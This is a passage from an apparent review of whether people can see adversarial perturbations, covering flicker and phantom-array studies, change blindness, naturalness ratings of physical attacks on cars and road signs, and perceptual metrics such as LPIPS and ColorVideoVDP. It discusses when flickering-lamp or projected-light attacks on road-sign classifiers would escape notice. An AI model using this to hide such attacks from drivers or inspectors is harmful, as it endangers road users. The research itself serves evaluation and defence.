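With the uniform rectangle, sensitivity fell to zero near 65 Hz, as in earlier research. With the edge, everyone saw flicker above 200 Hz, the median observer saw it above 500 Hz, and several people reported it above 800 Hz. The contrast could not exceed 95%, so the 500 Hz figure applies to light that switches almost completely on and off. Weaker flicker would disappear at a lower frequency.

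Davis and colleagues think the observers saw the flicker because their eyes made saccades across the edge. To test this, they defocused the projector, which spread the edge over 6 millimetres. Two observers repeated the test and were less sensitive to the flicker when the edge was blurred, as the explanation predicts. But the researchers didn't record eye movements or ask anyone to keep their eyes still, so the evidence for saccades is indirect. Two observers also saw fast flicker in red, green and blue light, most easily in green.

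The method relied on the observers' own judgement, and there were no trials with steady light to show how often they would report flicker that wasn't there. They also always saw the uniform light first. Still, the same people used the same method in both tests and stopped seeing flicker in the uniform light near 65 Hz, so a general habit of saying "yes" can't explain such a large difference between the tests.

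### How many people see the phantom array?

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Saccadic eye movement speed is related to variations in phantom array*, used a stricter method. In a dark room, people moved their eyes past a tiny, very bright white light. They did this twice, once with the light flickering at a test frequency and once at 60,000 Hz, then said which time they had seen the phantom array. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

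With eye movements of 30 degrees, people were right 94% of the time at 1,000 Hz and 78% at 5,000 Hz. With movements of 15 degrees, which were slower, they were right more than 75% of the time only up to 4,000 Hz. People whose eyes moved faster could generally see the effect at higher frequencies. However, six of the 27 recruits couldn't see it at 1,000 Hz and did not continue, so these figures overstate how well a random group would do.

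A dimmer and larger light gave a lower limit. In *Perisaccadic perception of flashing stimulus*, Stanikunas, Bliumas and colleagues (2026) had 19 people move their eyes across a flashing red light and count the dashes they saw. Sixteen could see dashes at 1,000 Hz, ten at 1,600 Hz, three at 2,000 Hz and one at 3,500 Hz. They saw only about 10 dashes on average, although the light had left about 104 on the retina. The brain evidently discards most of the pattern, but people can still notice the flicker from what remains.

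The size of the light probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. The red light was 0.24 degrees wide, and the eyes moved at about 270 degrees per second on average. At around 1,100 Hz, the distance between successive images therefore equals the width of the light, and at higher frequencies the images overlap. Kang and colleagues used a white light only 0.011 degrees wide, so its images would stay separate at much higher frequencies.

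### Letters that should have disappeared

According to the Talbot–Plateau law, a light that flickers too fast to see looks as bright as a steady light with the same average intensity. In *Anomalous contrast as an adaptive violation of the Talbot-Plateau law*, Greene and Morrison (2026) found conditions in which the law fails.

Letters flickered at 250 Hz on a panel of red lights, against a steady background with the same average brightness, so they should have been invisible. When the bright and dark parts of each cycle were equally long, twelve observers named solid letters about 40% of the time and outlined letters no better than chance. When the bright part lasted only two millionths of a second but was far brighter, they named about 85% of the solid letters and 75% of the outlined ones. In a separate test with five people, most of the letters with brief flashes were still readable at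 250 Hz, although almost nobody saw them flicker.

The observers in that condition noticed a steady-looking shape produced by the flicker. Researchers who only asked people whether a light flickers would miss this. But the flashes were about 2,000 times as bright as the background, which ordinary lamps don't produce, so the effect may not occur with the light used in the attacks.

In another test, closer to everyday conditions, Greene and Morrison again used equal bright and dark periods but made the letters jiggle, and recognition of the solid letters rose sharply. They attribute this to nerve cells in the retina that respond to motion. A simpler explanation may be that lights at the edges of the letters differed from the background in average brightness. The letters moved every 10 milliseconds, which is two and a half cycles at 250 Hz. If the flicker continued without a break, a light at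 an edge could have had three bright periods and only two dark ones before the letter moved on. Moving objects under a flickering lamp produce the same kind of imbalance at their edges, so the result is relevant to the attacks under either explanation.

### From the laboratory to a lit road sign

The 500 Hz figure doesn't directly apply to a lamp that lights an object. In the experiment by Davis and colleagues, the two sides of the edge kept swapping, so that one was bright while the other was dark. A lamp brightens and dims everything it lights at the same time, so the black parts of a sign never become brighter than the white parts.

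The uniform rectangle in the first test may be a better comparison. It had a sharp border between flickering light and the steady light around it, yet observers stopped seeing flicker near 65 Hz. The border was usually also a lasting edge in brightness, which may have masked faint repeated images beside it. The edge in the middle of the second rectangle averaged out over time, which left no lasting edge there to mask them. The outlines on a sign are also lasting edges and may hide repeated images in the same way.

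Small, bright details are more likely to make the flicker visible. To a driver 25 metres away, a white letter stroke 4 centimetres wide on a dark sign spans about 0.09 degrees. If the light flickers at 500 Hz, a saccade of 400 degrees per second would leave copies of the stroke 0.8 degrees apart, with gaps between them. A plain white board 75 centimetres wide at the same distance spans 1.7 degrees, so its copies would overlap and the flicker would mostly average out.

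The car's movement matters less. At 30 kilometres per hour, a sign 3 metres to the side of the road and 25 metres ahead drifts across the driver's view at about 2 degrees per second. At 500 Hz, successive images would be less than a hundredth of a degree apart. A driver who noticed the flicker would probably do so while glancing towards or away from the sign.

Hibbard and colleagues support the idea that people can see these effects outside the laboratory. They explain that the phantom array can arise from the outlines of lit objects as well as from the lamp, and that it can interfere with reading. Many car lights flicker at 200 Hz, and drivers can find the repeated images annoying at night. Some people are much more sensitive than others, partly because saccade speed varies about twofold between people and contrast sensitivity about fourfold. People with migraine find the effect especially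 unpleasant.

Fast flicker can also affect people who never see it. Hibbard and colleagues cite evidence that fluorescent lamps flickering at 100 Hz caused headaches, and brain scans show a response to flicker at that frequency. Someone who worked all day under an attacker's lamp might complain about it without knowing why, but a driver who passed a sign in a few seconds probably wouldn't.

Daylight adds steady light, which lowers the contrast. This makes all of this harder to notice, but it also weakens the attack. Guo, Wu and colleagues found that their lamp fooled the camera less often as the surrounding light increased. They suggest using a stronger lamp to compensate, but that would also restore the contrast for human observers. The attack is therefore likely to work best in dim surroundings, where the phantom array is also easiest to see.

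### How to test whether the light is invisible

Observers would have to look at the real lamp and the real object. A video wouldn't be enough, because the camera would add stripes and an ordinary screen can't reproduce flicker at 500 Hz. The still photographs that Sayles and colleagues offer as the human view aren't enough either, because they can't show what happens when someone's eyes move.

Researchers should compare the flickering light with a steady one of the same average brightness and colour. Observers could see both, one after the other in random order, and choose the one that flickered or looked odd, as in the experiment by Kang and colleagues. The researchers should test a plain surface, a patterned one and a moving one, in daylight and at dusk. They should let observers move their eyes freely, and they shouldn't exclude people who are unusually good or bad at seeing the phantom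 array. Recording the light with a fast sensor would also let others calculate its SVM and look for slow waves.

Such a test would show whether people can notice the light when they try. Guo, Wu and colleagues instead propose a study of suspicion, in which people would rate traffic signs with no lamp, an ordinary lamp, the attacking lamp, or stickers and paint. To learn whether anyone notices without a warning, the researchers would also need a group who walk or drive past and answer questions afterwards.

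The group would have to be fairly large. If none of 30 people noticed anything, the true rate of noticing could still be almost 10%, and hundreds of drivers may pass a road sign in a day.

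## What else decides whether an observer notices?

People can spot a change at once or miss it for ten seconds or more, depending on how they view the original and altered images. When the two alternate on the same part of a screen, even a tiny difference is visible as a flicker. When a blank screen separates them for less than a tenth of a second, people can overlook an object that jumps to a new position. The perturbation's p-norm and total variation (TV) are the same in both cases. Viewers may also see a change but find it unremarkable, and these formulas don't measure that.

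### Alternating the original and the copy

Two pictures side by side are hard to compare because the viewer has to remember a detail from one while looking for it in the other. In *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, Men, Lin and colleagues (2021) liken this to children's spot-the-difference puzzles. If the pictures alternate in the same place, everything they share stays still and only the differences flicker.

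Image-compression laboratories use this effect to check whether a compressed picture looks the same as the original. Researchers introduced the method in 2014, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 29170-2 (also called JPEG AIC-2), adopted it a year later. The observer sees the original next to a picture that keeps switching between the original and the compressed copy. According to *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025), the observer must pick the one that doesn't flicker. Someone who sees no flicker will be right half the time by guessing.

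The 2014 method switched pictures at 7.5 Hz and the standard recommends 10 Hz, both close to the 8 Hz at which people see flicker best. But these figures may count picture changes rather than full cycles. Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*, show each picture for 100 milliseconds and call this 10 Hz, but a full cycle takes two pictures, so the light flickers at 5 Hz. By the display-industry formula, people are about 83% as sensitive to flicker at 5 Hz as at 8 Hz.

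The same formula implies that an observer could barely see a plain mid-grey picture flicker when it alternates with a copy one level brighter. Sen and colleagues' participants compared pictures from memory and needed 9.5 levels to notice a change to the whole panda picture. Texture in the photograph probably explains part of the difference.

Men and colleagues measured how much alternation helps. They altered ten pictures in seven ways, including blur, noise and compression, at 12 strengths. Online participants saw the original picture between two altered versions and chose the version that looked more like the original. In the flicker test, each altered picture alternated with the original, and participants chose the one that flickered more. The researchers also tried enlarging the pictures and exaggerating the differences. A "not sure" answer counted as half right.

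| Viewing method | Correct answers | Distance of the strongest alteration from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Still | 77% | 3 JND |
| Still and enlarged | 80% | about 4 JND |
| Alternating | 85% | 5 JND |
| Alternating and enlarged | 88% | about 6.5 JND |
| Alternating, enlarged and exaggerated | 86% | close to 9 JND |

One JND here corresponds to 75% correct answers. Alternation helped most with faint alterations, where it more than doubled people's sensitivity.

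A claim that a change is "below one JND" means little unless the researchers say how people viewed it. In one test by Testolina and colleagues, participants held down a button to switch between the original and a compressed copy, at most twice a second. They reached 75% correct at the fourth of ten compression levels. When the images alternated rapidly, were enlarged and had their differences doubled, participants reached 75% near the second level. A copy at the third level could therefore pass as identical in one test but not the other. Testolina and colleagues expect the threshold of the standard flicker test to fall between these two thresholds.

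If nobody sees a perturbation flicker against the original, that is strong evidence that it is invisible. The method also reveals differences that people might never notice in ordinary viewing, without the original, which is why researchers quoted by Men and colleagues recommend it as a cautious check. *JPEG AIC2026* (2026) points out that it doesn't show how good or bad a picture looks. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 29170-3, adds a scale for that.

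The volunteers in the *h-space* study compared photographs side by side. They might have spotted the changes they missed if the photographs had alternated.

### Large changes that people miss

Alternating two pictures can hide a change instead of revealing it if a short blank separates them. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, took 48 colour pictures of real scenes and made one large change to each by removing, moving or recolouring an object. Observers saw the original twice, then the altered copy twice. Each picture appeared for 240 milliseconds and was followed by a grey screen for 80 milliseconds. The cycle repeated until the observer pressed a key or a minute had passed. The ten observers in each experiment knew what kinds of change to expect and had practised on six examples.

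Five other people had described each scene beforehand. The researchers called an object "central" if at least three of them mentioned it and "marginal" if nobody did. Observers took 4.7 seconds on average to find a change to a central object and 10.9 seconds to find a marginal one. Some marginal changes took more than 50 seconds. This failure to see large changes is called change blindness. When the researchers removed the blanks, observers found the changes in 0.9 seconds on average.

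Observers found the changing object much faster when the researchers named it in advance, so the objects were easy enough to see. Showing each picture for 560 milliseconds without interruption made little difference, so the observers hadn't run out of time to take in the scene.

Rensink (2018), in *To Have Seen or Not to Have Seen*, explains that a sudden change normally produces a motion signal that draws attention to its location. A blank between the two pictures makes the whole image flash, which hides that signal, and the observer then has to search the scene piece by piece. An eye movement, a blink or a cut in a film can have the same effect. Researchers still disagree about the role of memory. According to *Detecting multiple simultaneous and sequential feature changes*, some think people store too little of the first picture to compare it with the second, while others think they store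 enough but soon lose it.

People took about twice as long to find the marginal changes as the central ones, even though the marginal changes covered over 20% more area, with similar differences in brightness and colour. A p-norm would therefore tend to rank these changes in the wrong order. However, *Change Blindness Is Influenced by Both Contrast Energy and Subjective Importance* reports that detection depends on both how strong the change is and how important the region seems to the viewer.

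The results are most relevant to perturbations confined to one place, such as a patch. An attacker may gain more by hiding a patch in a dull corner of the background than by making it slightly fainter or smoother. Viewers don't have to search for noise that covers the whole picture, because every spot has changed. But a blank screen between the original and altered pictures would still remove the flash that accompanies the change, so viewers would have to remember the original or recognise the noise as noise.

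The tints in a flickering video perturbation follow one another without blanks between them, so viewers can see the flicker without having seen the original. The grey screen that Hwang and colleagues placed between the original clip and the altered one couldn't hide flicker within the altered clip. But viewers may miss a tint change that happens only when the film cuts to another scene, even though it adds as much to roughness as the same change in the middle of a shot.

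### With the original, from memory or without warning

Studies that report a perturbation as "imperceptible" may have tested quite different abilities.

| What people see | Example | What it means if they notice nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The original and the copy in rapid alternation | ISO/IEC 29170-2 | The change is too faint to flash |
| Both images side by side | *h-space* study | People can't find the difference by looking back and forth |
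| One after the other, with a gap | Hwang and colleagues | People can't tell the copy from their memory of the original |
| One image, after a warning | Fazlija and colleagues | The image shows no recognisable sign of tampering |
| One image, without a warning | A guard who expects nothing unusual | The change didn't attract attention |

An attack that passes the flicker test would probably pass the others too, but an attack that passes the others may still fail the flicker test, because some perturbations are obvious only next to the original. If an attacker slightly darkens a photograph, for example, someone who never saw the original has no reason to think it was once lighter.

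Slow switching falls between rapid alternation and comparison from memory. *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025) describes a test in which people switch between the original and a copy in the same place, then rate how damaged the copy looks. They can switch at most twice a second, because faster switching would exaggerate the differences. But the ratings of faint changes were unreliable. The researchers discarded 104 of 179 batches of answers because participants had done badly on the check questions, and a few compressed pictures scored better than the originals. Researchers who rely on ratings of adversarial images could easily mistake this kind of noise for evidence that the changes are invisible.

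Warning observers can matter as much as showing them the original image. Rensink (2000) explains in a commentary that people who concentrate on one object or event often fail to report something unexpected in plain view, an effect called inattentional blindness. Rensink and colleagues contrast this with change blindness. People who suspect that an extra object may appear usually see it, even if they spread their attention thinly over the whole picture. Knowing that something will change helps much less, because they still have to attend to the right object at the right moment.

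Someone who sees only the attacked image can't compare it with the original, so they have to notice that something looks out of place. A warning should therefore help a lot, and studies that warn their participants may greatly overstate how often a passer-by would notice a patch. Testing without a warning requires many people, because each person knows what to look for after the first question about anything odd and so can take part only once.

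Rensink began this research at a laboratory funded by the carmaker Nissan, partly to understand accidents in which drivers look straight at a car or pedestrian and fail to see it. A driver could overlook tampering on a road sign in the same way, but an inspector who walks up to the sign to check it for damage would probably notice it.

### Claims that people will explain it away

Attackers who can't make a perturbation invisible often argue that people won't find it suspicious. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes this part of its definition by requiring a physical attack to be natural, meaning "perceptible but not conspicuous". The definition limits how suspicious the result seems to people, rather than limiting the size of δ as the usual definition does. It expresses this limit in norm notation but doesn't include a way to calculate it, so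 someone would have to ask people or choose another proxy.

Pony and colleagues suggest that viewers may blame the flicker on changing light or the camera's sensor. They rely on this argument mainly for perturbations that have to be strong enough to see, such as the universal tints, but it seems less convincing for those than for weaker tints. The universal pattern for the I3D classifier changes the picture by an average of about 40 levels, and its ratio of roughness to thickness implies a typical frequency of about 4 Hz. Passing clouds change the light much more slowly. A faulty lamp could flicker that fast, but it would rarely change colour.

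An innocent explanation might not save the attack either. Someone who thinks the lamp is broken may replace it.

Pony and colleagues report no test of whether viewers mistake the attack for a lighting fault. A researcher could show people some videos with the attack, some with the same tints in shuffled order, and some with real lighting faults, then ask whether anything seemed odd and, after that, what they thought had caused it, in their own words. If viewers gave the same explanations for the attack as for the real faults, that would be some evidence that they mistake one for the other.

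Hu and Shi (2022), in *Adversarial Catoptric Light*, similarly claim that human observers have difficulty telling their attack from a natural reflection. They shine a coloured triangle onto a road sign at night to imitate a stray reflection, using equipment that costs less than $20. Outdoors, 83.5% of their attempts fooled the classifier. Their evidence for the claim about observers is a set of example photographs, and they report no experiment with observers.

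Some of their design choices do take appearance into account. In simulations at the brightness they chose for the real attack, a nine-sided patch of light succeeded 95.8% of the time and a triangle 87.9%. They kept the triangle because shapes with more sides would look unnatural and be harder to project. Among colours, magenta fooled the classifier most often, at 96.6%, but few people would expect a magenta reflection on a road sign, so they suggest colours such as white and yellow for the real attack.

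TV would be a poor guide to whether such a patch looks natural. A triangle of even light has a low TV because only its outline contributes. Changing the light from white to magenta lowers the TV further, since magenta light doesn't affect the green channel, but it would almost certainly make the triangle look stranger.

### Ratings of how natural attacks look

The largest test of such claims concerns attacks that change the appearance of cars. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) first surveyed 48 physical attacks. Twenty were presented as natural or stealthy, but 11 of those 20 papers contained no experiment to support the claim, and only five included a test with people.

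Li and colleagues then used a driving simulator to make 2,688 pictures of cars. The pictures covered five attacks, an ordinary painted design and an unaltered car, each shown in the same 384 combinations of viewing angle, distance, lighting and background. The researchers recruited 126 people on a university campus. Each participant looked at a picture for 2.5 seconds, without the original beside it, and rated how natural it looked from 1 to 5. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

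The unaltered cars averaged 3.93, and the most natural-looking attack averaged 2.77. Two of the other attacks had been presented by their designers as more natural than earlier ones. The unaltered cars scored well below 5, perhaps because the simulated scenes didn't look entirely real, so the gap between the scores is more informative than either score alone.

Attacks looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light, and choosing better viewing conditions raised naturalness ratings by up to 34.73%. Viewing conditions could also reverse the ranking of two attacks. The UPC attack looked more natural than the AdvCam attack overall, but AdvCam looked more natural at 10 metres and from some angles. A researcher who photographs both attacks from one spot could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about which looks more natural overall, even if the test is otherwise fair.

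The subject of the pattern also affected the ratings. Three of the attacks disguise their patterns as a familiar picture, such as a bird or a smiling face. Replacing these with a picture of a cat raised the ratings by 5% to 8%. People also gave lower ratings when their gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the car. This could mean that odd patterns attract the eye, or that people find more to object to when they look closely.

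Li and colleagues didn't test whether smoothness predicted people's ratings, because total variation (TV) wasn't among their formulas. The existing formulas they tested predicted the ratings poorly. The rank correlation was 0.46 for structural similarity (SSIM) and 0.36 for the signal-to-noise ratio. On 504 photographs of real scenes, the correlations fell to 0.36 and 0.32.

Distance may explain part of this weak agreement. A car farther away fills fewer pixels, so the same painted pattern changes less of the picture and scores better on both formulas. People also found distant attacks more natural, so their judgments and the scores could agree somewhat even if neither formula distinguishes natural patterns from odd ones.

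TV would have the same problem, but a researcher could use the pictures for a fairer test. Each picture of an attacked car has a matching picture of the unaltered car, seen from the same position in the same light. The researcher could subtract one picture from the other, calculate the TV of the difference, and compare the attacks only within each view. They would also have to account for the strength of each pattern.

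Such a test would still measure naturalness rather than suspicion. A driver might find a cartoon on a car bonnet very unnatural but assume the owner likes cartoons, much as people accepted the pandas on the altered traffic signs.

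## Do models of human vision predict visibility better?

Models that imitate human vision often predict visibility better than p-norms do, though sometimes only slightly. They work best when people compare noisy pictures with the originals, and poorly when people judge recoloured or regenerated pictures on their own. The studies below didn't include total variation (TV) or roughness, so the argument for preferring a vision model to either is based on what the model takes into account, such as viewing distance, brightness and texture.

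### Comparing pictures inside a neural network

The best-known learned measure is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares how an image classifier responds to two pictures. The classifier has several layers of filters. At each position in the picture, a layer produces a list of numbers, one for each filter. LPIPS scales every list to a length of 1, subtracts one picture's lists from the other's, and combines the differences:

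d = √( Σ over layers of [average over positions of ‖difference between the scaled lists‖₂²] )

The original version also gives some filters more weight than others, based on people's judgements of similarity, but LPIPS works well without these weights.

The scaling acts much like masking. Suppose two filters respond to a plain area with 3 and 4, and a perturbation raises the first response to 4. The scaled list moves from (0.60, 0.80) to (0.71, 0.71), a distance of 0.14. In a busy area with responses of 30 and 40, the same rise of 1 moves the scaled list by only 0.016. TV has no such adjustment, so a perturbation has the same TV in both areas.

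LPIPS averages over positions, so a small patch can have a low distance even if anyone would spot it. If a perturbation affects one position in a hundred, a layer's distance is a tenth of what it would be if every position changed by the same amount.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi) compared LPIPS with people's answers for seven attacks, each at three strengths. One attack capped the perturbation's ∞-norm, one capped its 2-norm, one altered the numbers that JPEG compression stores, one shifted pixels slightly and one changed colours. The other two searched for the most damaging picture within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original.

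Online participants saw one picture of a pair for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other picture for a second. They then said whether the two were the same or different. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. They answered "different" for only 4.1% of the identical pairs, so they weren't guessing much.

The share of "different" answers for an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with its average LPIPS distance when LPIPS used AlexNet, an early image classifier, and a slightly lower one with a newer classifier. Even untrained networks, whose filters are random, did better than the 2-norm, so part of the benefit must come from how LPIPS compares pictures rather than from what the network has learned.

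The figure of 0.94 describes averages over many pictures. It shows that LPIPS can rank attacks, but LPIPS could be much less accurate at ranking individual pictures.

### Why an earlier network distance failed

The network distance in Sen and colleagues' experiment did badly, but it used only the last hidden layer of the network under attack. That layer mostly reflects what the picture shows. LPIPS also uses earlier layers, which respond to edges and specks.

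The two studies also used different tests. Sen and colleagues looked for a measure that gave the same value for every just-noticeable change, whether the change affected a single red value or the whole picture. Laidlaw and colleagues fixed the perturbation strengths in advance and checked only whether the average distance rose with the share of people who noticed. A measure can pass Laidlaw and colleagues' test even if the distance at which people start to notice varies a lot.

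LPIPS might also fail Sen and colleagues' test. Changing a single pixel affects few positions in the early layers, so its LPIPS distance would be tiny compared with that of a change to the whole picture, even if both changes were just visible. Calculating LPIPS for their pictures would show whether it fails.

### Ratings of 360 attacked photographs

Fezza and colleagues tested older formulas, most of them designed to measure damage from compression, blur or ordinary noise. They altered twelve photographs with six attacks at five strengths, which gave 360 pictures. Eighteen people in a laboratory saw each altered picture beside its original and rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). They sat about seven times the picture's height from the screen, where one degree of visual angle covered roughly 37 pixels.

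The table shows how well some of the formulas predicted the average ratings. The first correlation allows for a curved relationship between a formula's values and the ratings, and the second compares only their rankings.

| Measure | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Most Apparent Distortion (MAD) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | 0.936 | 0.939 |
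| 2-norm | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| 0-norm | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| ∞-norm | 0.517 | 0.645 |

MAD came first. It combines a calculation for faint damage that a viewer has to search for with one for obvious damage. The calculation for faint damage takes contrast sensitivity and masking into account.

Fezza and colleagues conclude that p-norms are unsuitable and that the other formulas are a solid alternative. Their figures support this for the ∞-norm but hardly for the 2-norm. PSNR is

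10 · log₁₀(255² / average squared change),

so for pictures of the same size it contains the same information as the 2-norm. That is why both have a rank correlation of 0.958. Of the fifteen formulas, only MAD ranked the pictures better than the 2-norm did.

The wide range of perturbation strengths also makes high correlations easier to reach. The strongest FGSM perturbations were 200 times as strong as the weakest, and almost any measure of size can separate an obviously ruined picture from an intact one. An attacker cares more about the difference between ratings of 4.5 and 5. MAD's typical error was 0.28 points, so it would often get that comparison wrong.

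The ∞-norm can still help predict visibility within a single attack. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, people labelled single pictures as perturbed or clean. They flagged 42% of one attack's pictures when the ∞-norm was capped at 16 levels and 27.4% when it was capped at 8. But people spotted other attacks much more often at the 16-level cap, so the cap doesn't distinguish those attacks from this one.

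Researchers often report several formulas together, and these can disagree. *Anti-I2V* (2026), which alters photographs so that others can't easily turn them into fake videos, had the worst SSIM of six methods but the third-best LPIPS. The paper attributes this to the method mainly changing colour, which people notice less than SSIM implies. This is plausible, since people see fine colour detail poorly, but the comparison uses only formulas.

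### Judging a picture without the original

All these formulas compare the altered picture with the original, which an inspector usually doesn't have. Fazlija and colleagues tested fifteen such formulas, including LPIPS, SSIM and MAD, on pictures from their SCOOTER study, where people rated single pictures. TOPIQ, another measure based on a neural network, was the most consistent. Its rank correlation with the ratings reached 0.46 for one recolouring attack, but it was rarely above 0.3 and was −0.06 for another.

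Some of this weakness comes from having too few ratings. For the recolouring attack NCF, participants gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 pictures, fewer than two per picture, so a picture's average depended heavily on who happened to see it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because pictures from the attack AdvPP had about ten ratings each and TOPIQ's correlation was still close to zero.

The formulas also measured something different from what the participants judged. The formulas count every difference from the original, including those that nobody could notice without seeing the original. A slightly warped face may be close to the original and still look strange.

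Measures that compare whole sets of pictures did no better. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight measures, most of this kind, into one score. Of the six attacks, NCF scored best, although people had found its changes the most obvious.

They also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate single pictures on the same scale as the participants. Rating about 3,000 pictures would cost $4.90, a small fraction of the cost of a study with people. Across the six attacks, its average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the participants'. Its largest error was on AdvPP, the attack people found hardest to spot, which it rated +0.50 on average while people rated it −0.52. GPT-4o is now an old model, so newer ones may do better.

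### A limit for each spatial frequency

An attacker can limit each spatial frequency in the perturbation according to how well people see that frequency, instead of scoring the finished picture. *DASH* (2025) lists several attacks built on related ideas. One penalises changes to coarse patterns, another removes only fine detail that people can't see, and a third minimises a standard measure of colour difference.

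Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, calculated a separate limit for each frequency. They divided the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and expressed each block as a sum of 64 waves, as JPEG compression does. For each wave, they took the visibility threshold T from an older model:

log₁₀ T = log₁₀(T_min / (r + (1 − r) cos²θ)) + K (log₁₀ f − log₁₀ f_min)²

Here f is the wave's spatial frequency, and f_min is the frequency that people see best. T_min is the threshold at that frequency, and K sets how quickly the threshold rises on either side of f_min. The part with r and θ raises the threshold for diagonal patterns. T_min, f_min and K all depend on the brightness of the background.

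Deng and Karam assumed a screen with a maximum brightness of 175 candelas per square metre, seen from 60 centimetres. At that brightness, f_min is about 5.4 cycles per degree. They published limits only for this distance, but the formula also gives thresholds for other distances. The table shows the thresholds for three of the waves, in pixel levels on a mid-grey background.

| Wave | 30 cm | 60 cm | 120 cm |
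|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, 16 pixels per cycle | 21 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Straight, 5.3 pixels per cycle | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Finest diagonal | 1.6 | 8.6 | none |

A perturbation designed for one distance can therefore become visible at another. Compared with a viewer at 60 centimetres, one at 120 centimetres can see the broadest of these waves at a third of the strength, and one at 30 centimetres can see the finest at less than a fifth.

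The attack used limits twice as high as these thresholds, so some waves could be visible even at 60 centimetres. The limits also apply to each wave separately, so many faint waves can still add up to an obvious pattern. If every wave reached its limit, a typical pixel would change by about 23 levels. Deng and Karam's perturbations probably stayed well below that, because most of the finer waves didn't reach their limits.

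They compared their method with an ordinary universal attack capped at 10 levels. On the classifier ResNet-50, the ordinary attack changed the label of 84.2% of photographs. Their version with all frequencies changed 93.6%, and their version without the coarsest waves changed 91.7%. Judging from example pictures, they thought the version with all frequencies was about as visible as the ordinary attack and the version without the coarsest waves was nearly imperceptible.

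Their judgement casts doubt on the limits for coarse waves. If the limits had been equally strict at every frequency, removing the coarse waves shouldn't have made so much difference. One possible reason is that neighbouring blocks can join up into patterns broader than 8 pixels, which the model leaves out. Another is that the search pushed many of the coarse waves up to their limits.

The method takes little compute because an attacker needs to calculate the 64 limits only once. Unlike total variation, the limits depend on viewing distance and screen brightness. But they don't account for masking, so a wave has the same limit in a clear sky as in grass.

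### Dividing by the number of changed pixels

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, proposed a much simpler correction to the 2-norm. They had noticed that a concentrated patch is easier to see than scattered noise with the same 2-norm. Their normalised disturbance visibility index therefore divides the 2-norm by the number of changed points:

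NDV = 1000 · ‖δ‖₂ / (‖δ‖₀ + a small constant)

As evidence, they show three sets of pictures in which their own attack and an older one have nearly the same 2-norm. The older attack looks worse and has the higher index. They didn't test any observers.

The index overcorrects, because it falls as the changed area grows, even though people usually notice a larger area more easily. If an attacker changes s values by a levels each, the 2-norm is a√s and the index is 1000a/√s. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, people could just notice a small block on the cat at 35 levels and a large square at 12. A good measure would have about the same value for both, but the index is 30 times as high for the block.

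An attacker could also lower the index without making the perturbation harder to see. Suppose a patch of 50 by 50 pixels changes every colour value by 50 levels in a photograph 224 pixels wide and high. The index is 577. If the attacker also changes every colour value outside the patch by one level, the index drops to 29, although the patch is just as obvious.

The size of the picture also affects the index. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues' attack on one classifier has an index of 0.744 on tiny CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.084 on full-size photographs, although its 2-norm is more than five times as high on the full-size ones. The index doesn't account for spatial frequency, brightness, masking or viewing distance. In most respects it is a worse guide than the 2-norm it was meant to improve.

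### A model for video

A model of video has to account for flicker as well as pattern and colour. Mantiuk, Hanji and colleagues (2024), in *ColorVideoVDP*, combined all three in a program that compares a test video with the original:

1. It converts pixel values into the light that reaches the viewer, using the screen's size, resolution and brightness, the viewing distance and the light in the room.
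2. It separates this light into brightness, red–green and yellow–violet, then separates brightness into slow and fast changes. This gives four channels.
3. It divides each channel into bands of spatial frequency.
4. It multiplies the contrast in each band by human sensitivity to that band, taken from the castleCSF model of Ashraf and colleagues.
5. It reduces differences that the surrounding picture would mask.
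6. It combines what remains into a score, where 10 means that the videos are identical.

When two versions of a video are one point apart, about 75% of people would choose the higher-scoring one as better.

For most bands, step 5 uses the formula

D = |C_test − C_original|^2.264 / (1 + M),

where both contrasts are multiples of the detection threshold and M measures the masking. A difference of twice the threshold gives D = 4.8 on a plain background. If texture raises M to 9, D falls to 0.48. The program also lets one channel mask another. A strong colour pattern can hide a brightness pattern, for example, but a brightness pattern does little to hide a colour one.

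If a converter shows every frame twice, the roughness of an alternating tint halves, but its ColorVideoVDP score should stay about the same because ColorVideoVDP measures time in seconds, not frames.

| Measure | Viewing distance | Screen brightness | Masking | Speed of flicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | no | no | no | no |
| Roughness | no | no | no | per frame only |
| LPIPS | no | no | indirectly | no |
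| Deng and Karam's limits | yes | yes | no | no |
| ColorVideoVDP | yes | yes | yes | per second |

ColorVideoVDP also accounts for very broad patterns, which matters for attacks that tint the whole frame. An earlier model from the same group ignored patterns below 1 cycle per degree and would largely have missed an even tint. ColorVideoVDP handles the broadest band separately and applies no masking to it, so it may overestimate how visible a tint is in a busy scene. It could also underestimate a tint's visibility, because it assumes a patch about 3 degrees wide when it looks up sensitivity, and Cai and colleagues found that people see flicker more easily over larger areas.

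Mantiuk and colleagues trained the program on two datasets and tested it on those and three others. None of the five contained adversarial videos, so the results don't show how well it would predict the visibility of an attack. But some of the faults they studied are similar to adversarial perturbations. Seventy-seven people compared videos that had simulated screen defects, including fixed pixel-by-pixel noise, slowly shifting patches of colour, and colour errors that changed at random in every frame. The shifting colours were fairly visible on a web page but almost invisible in a dark scene with a bonfire.

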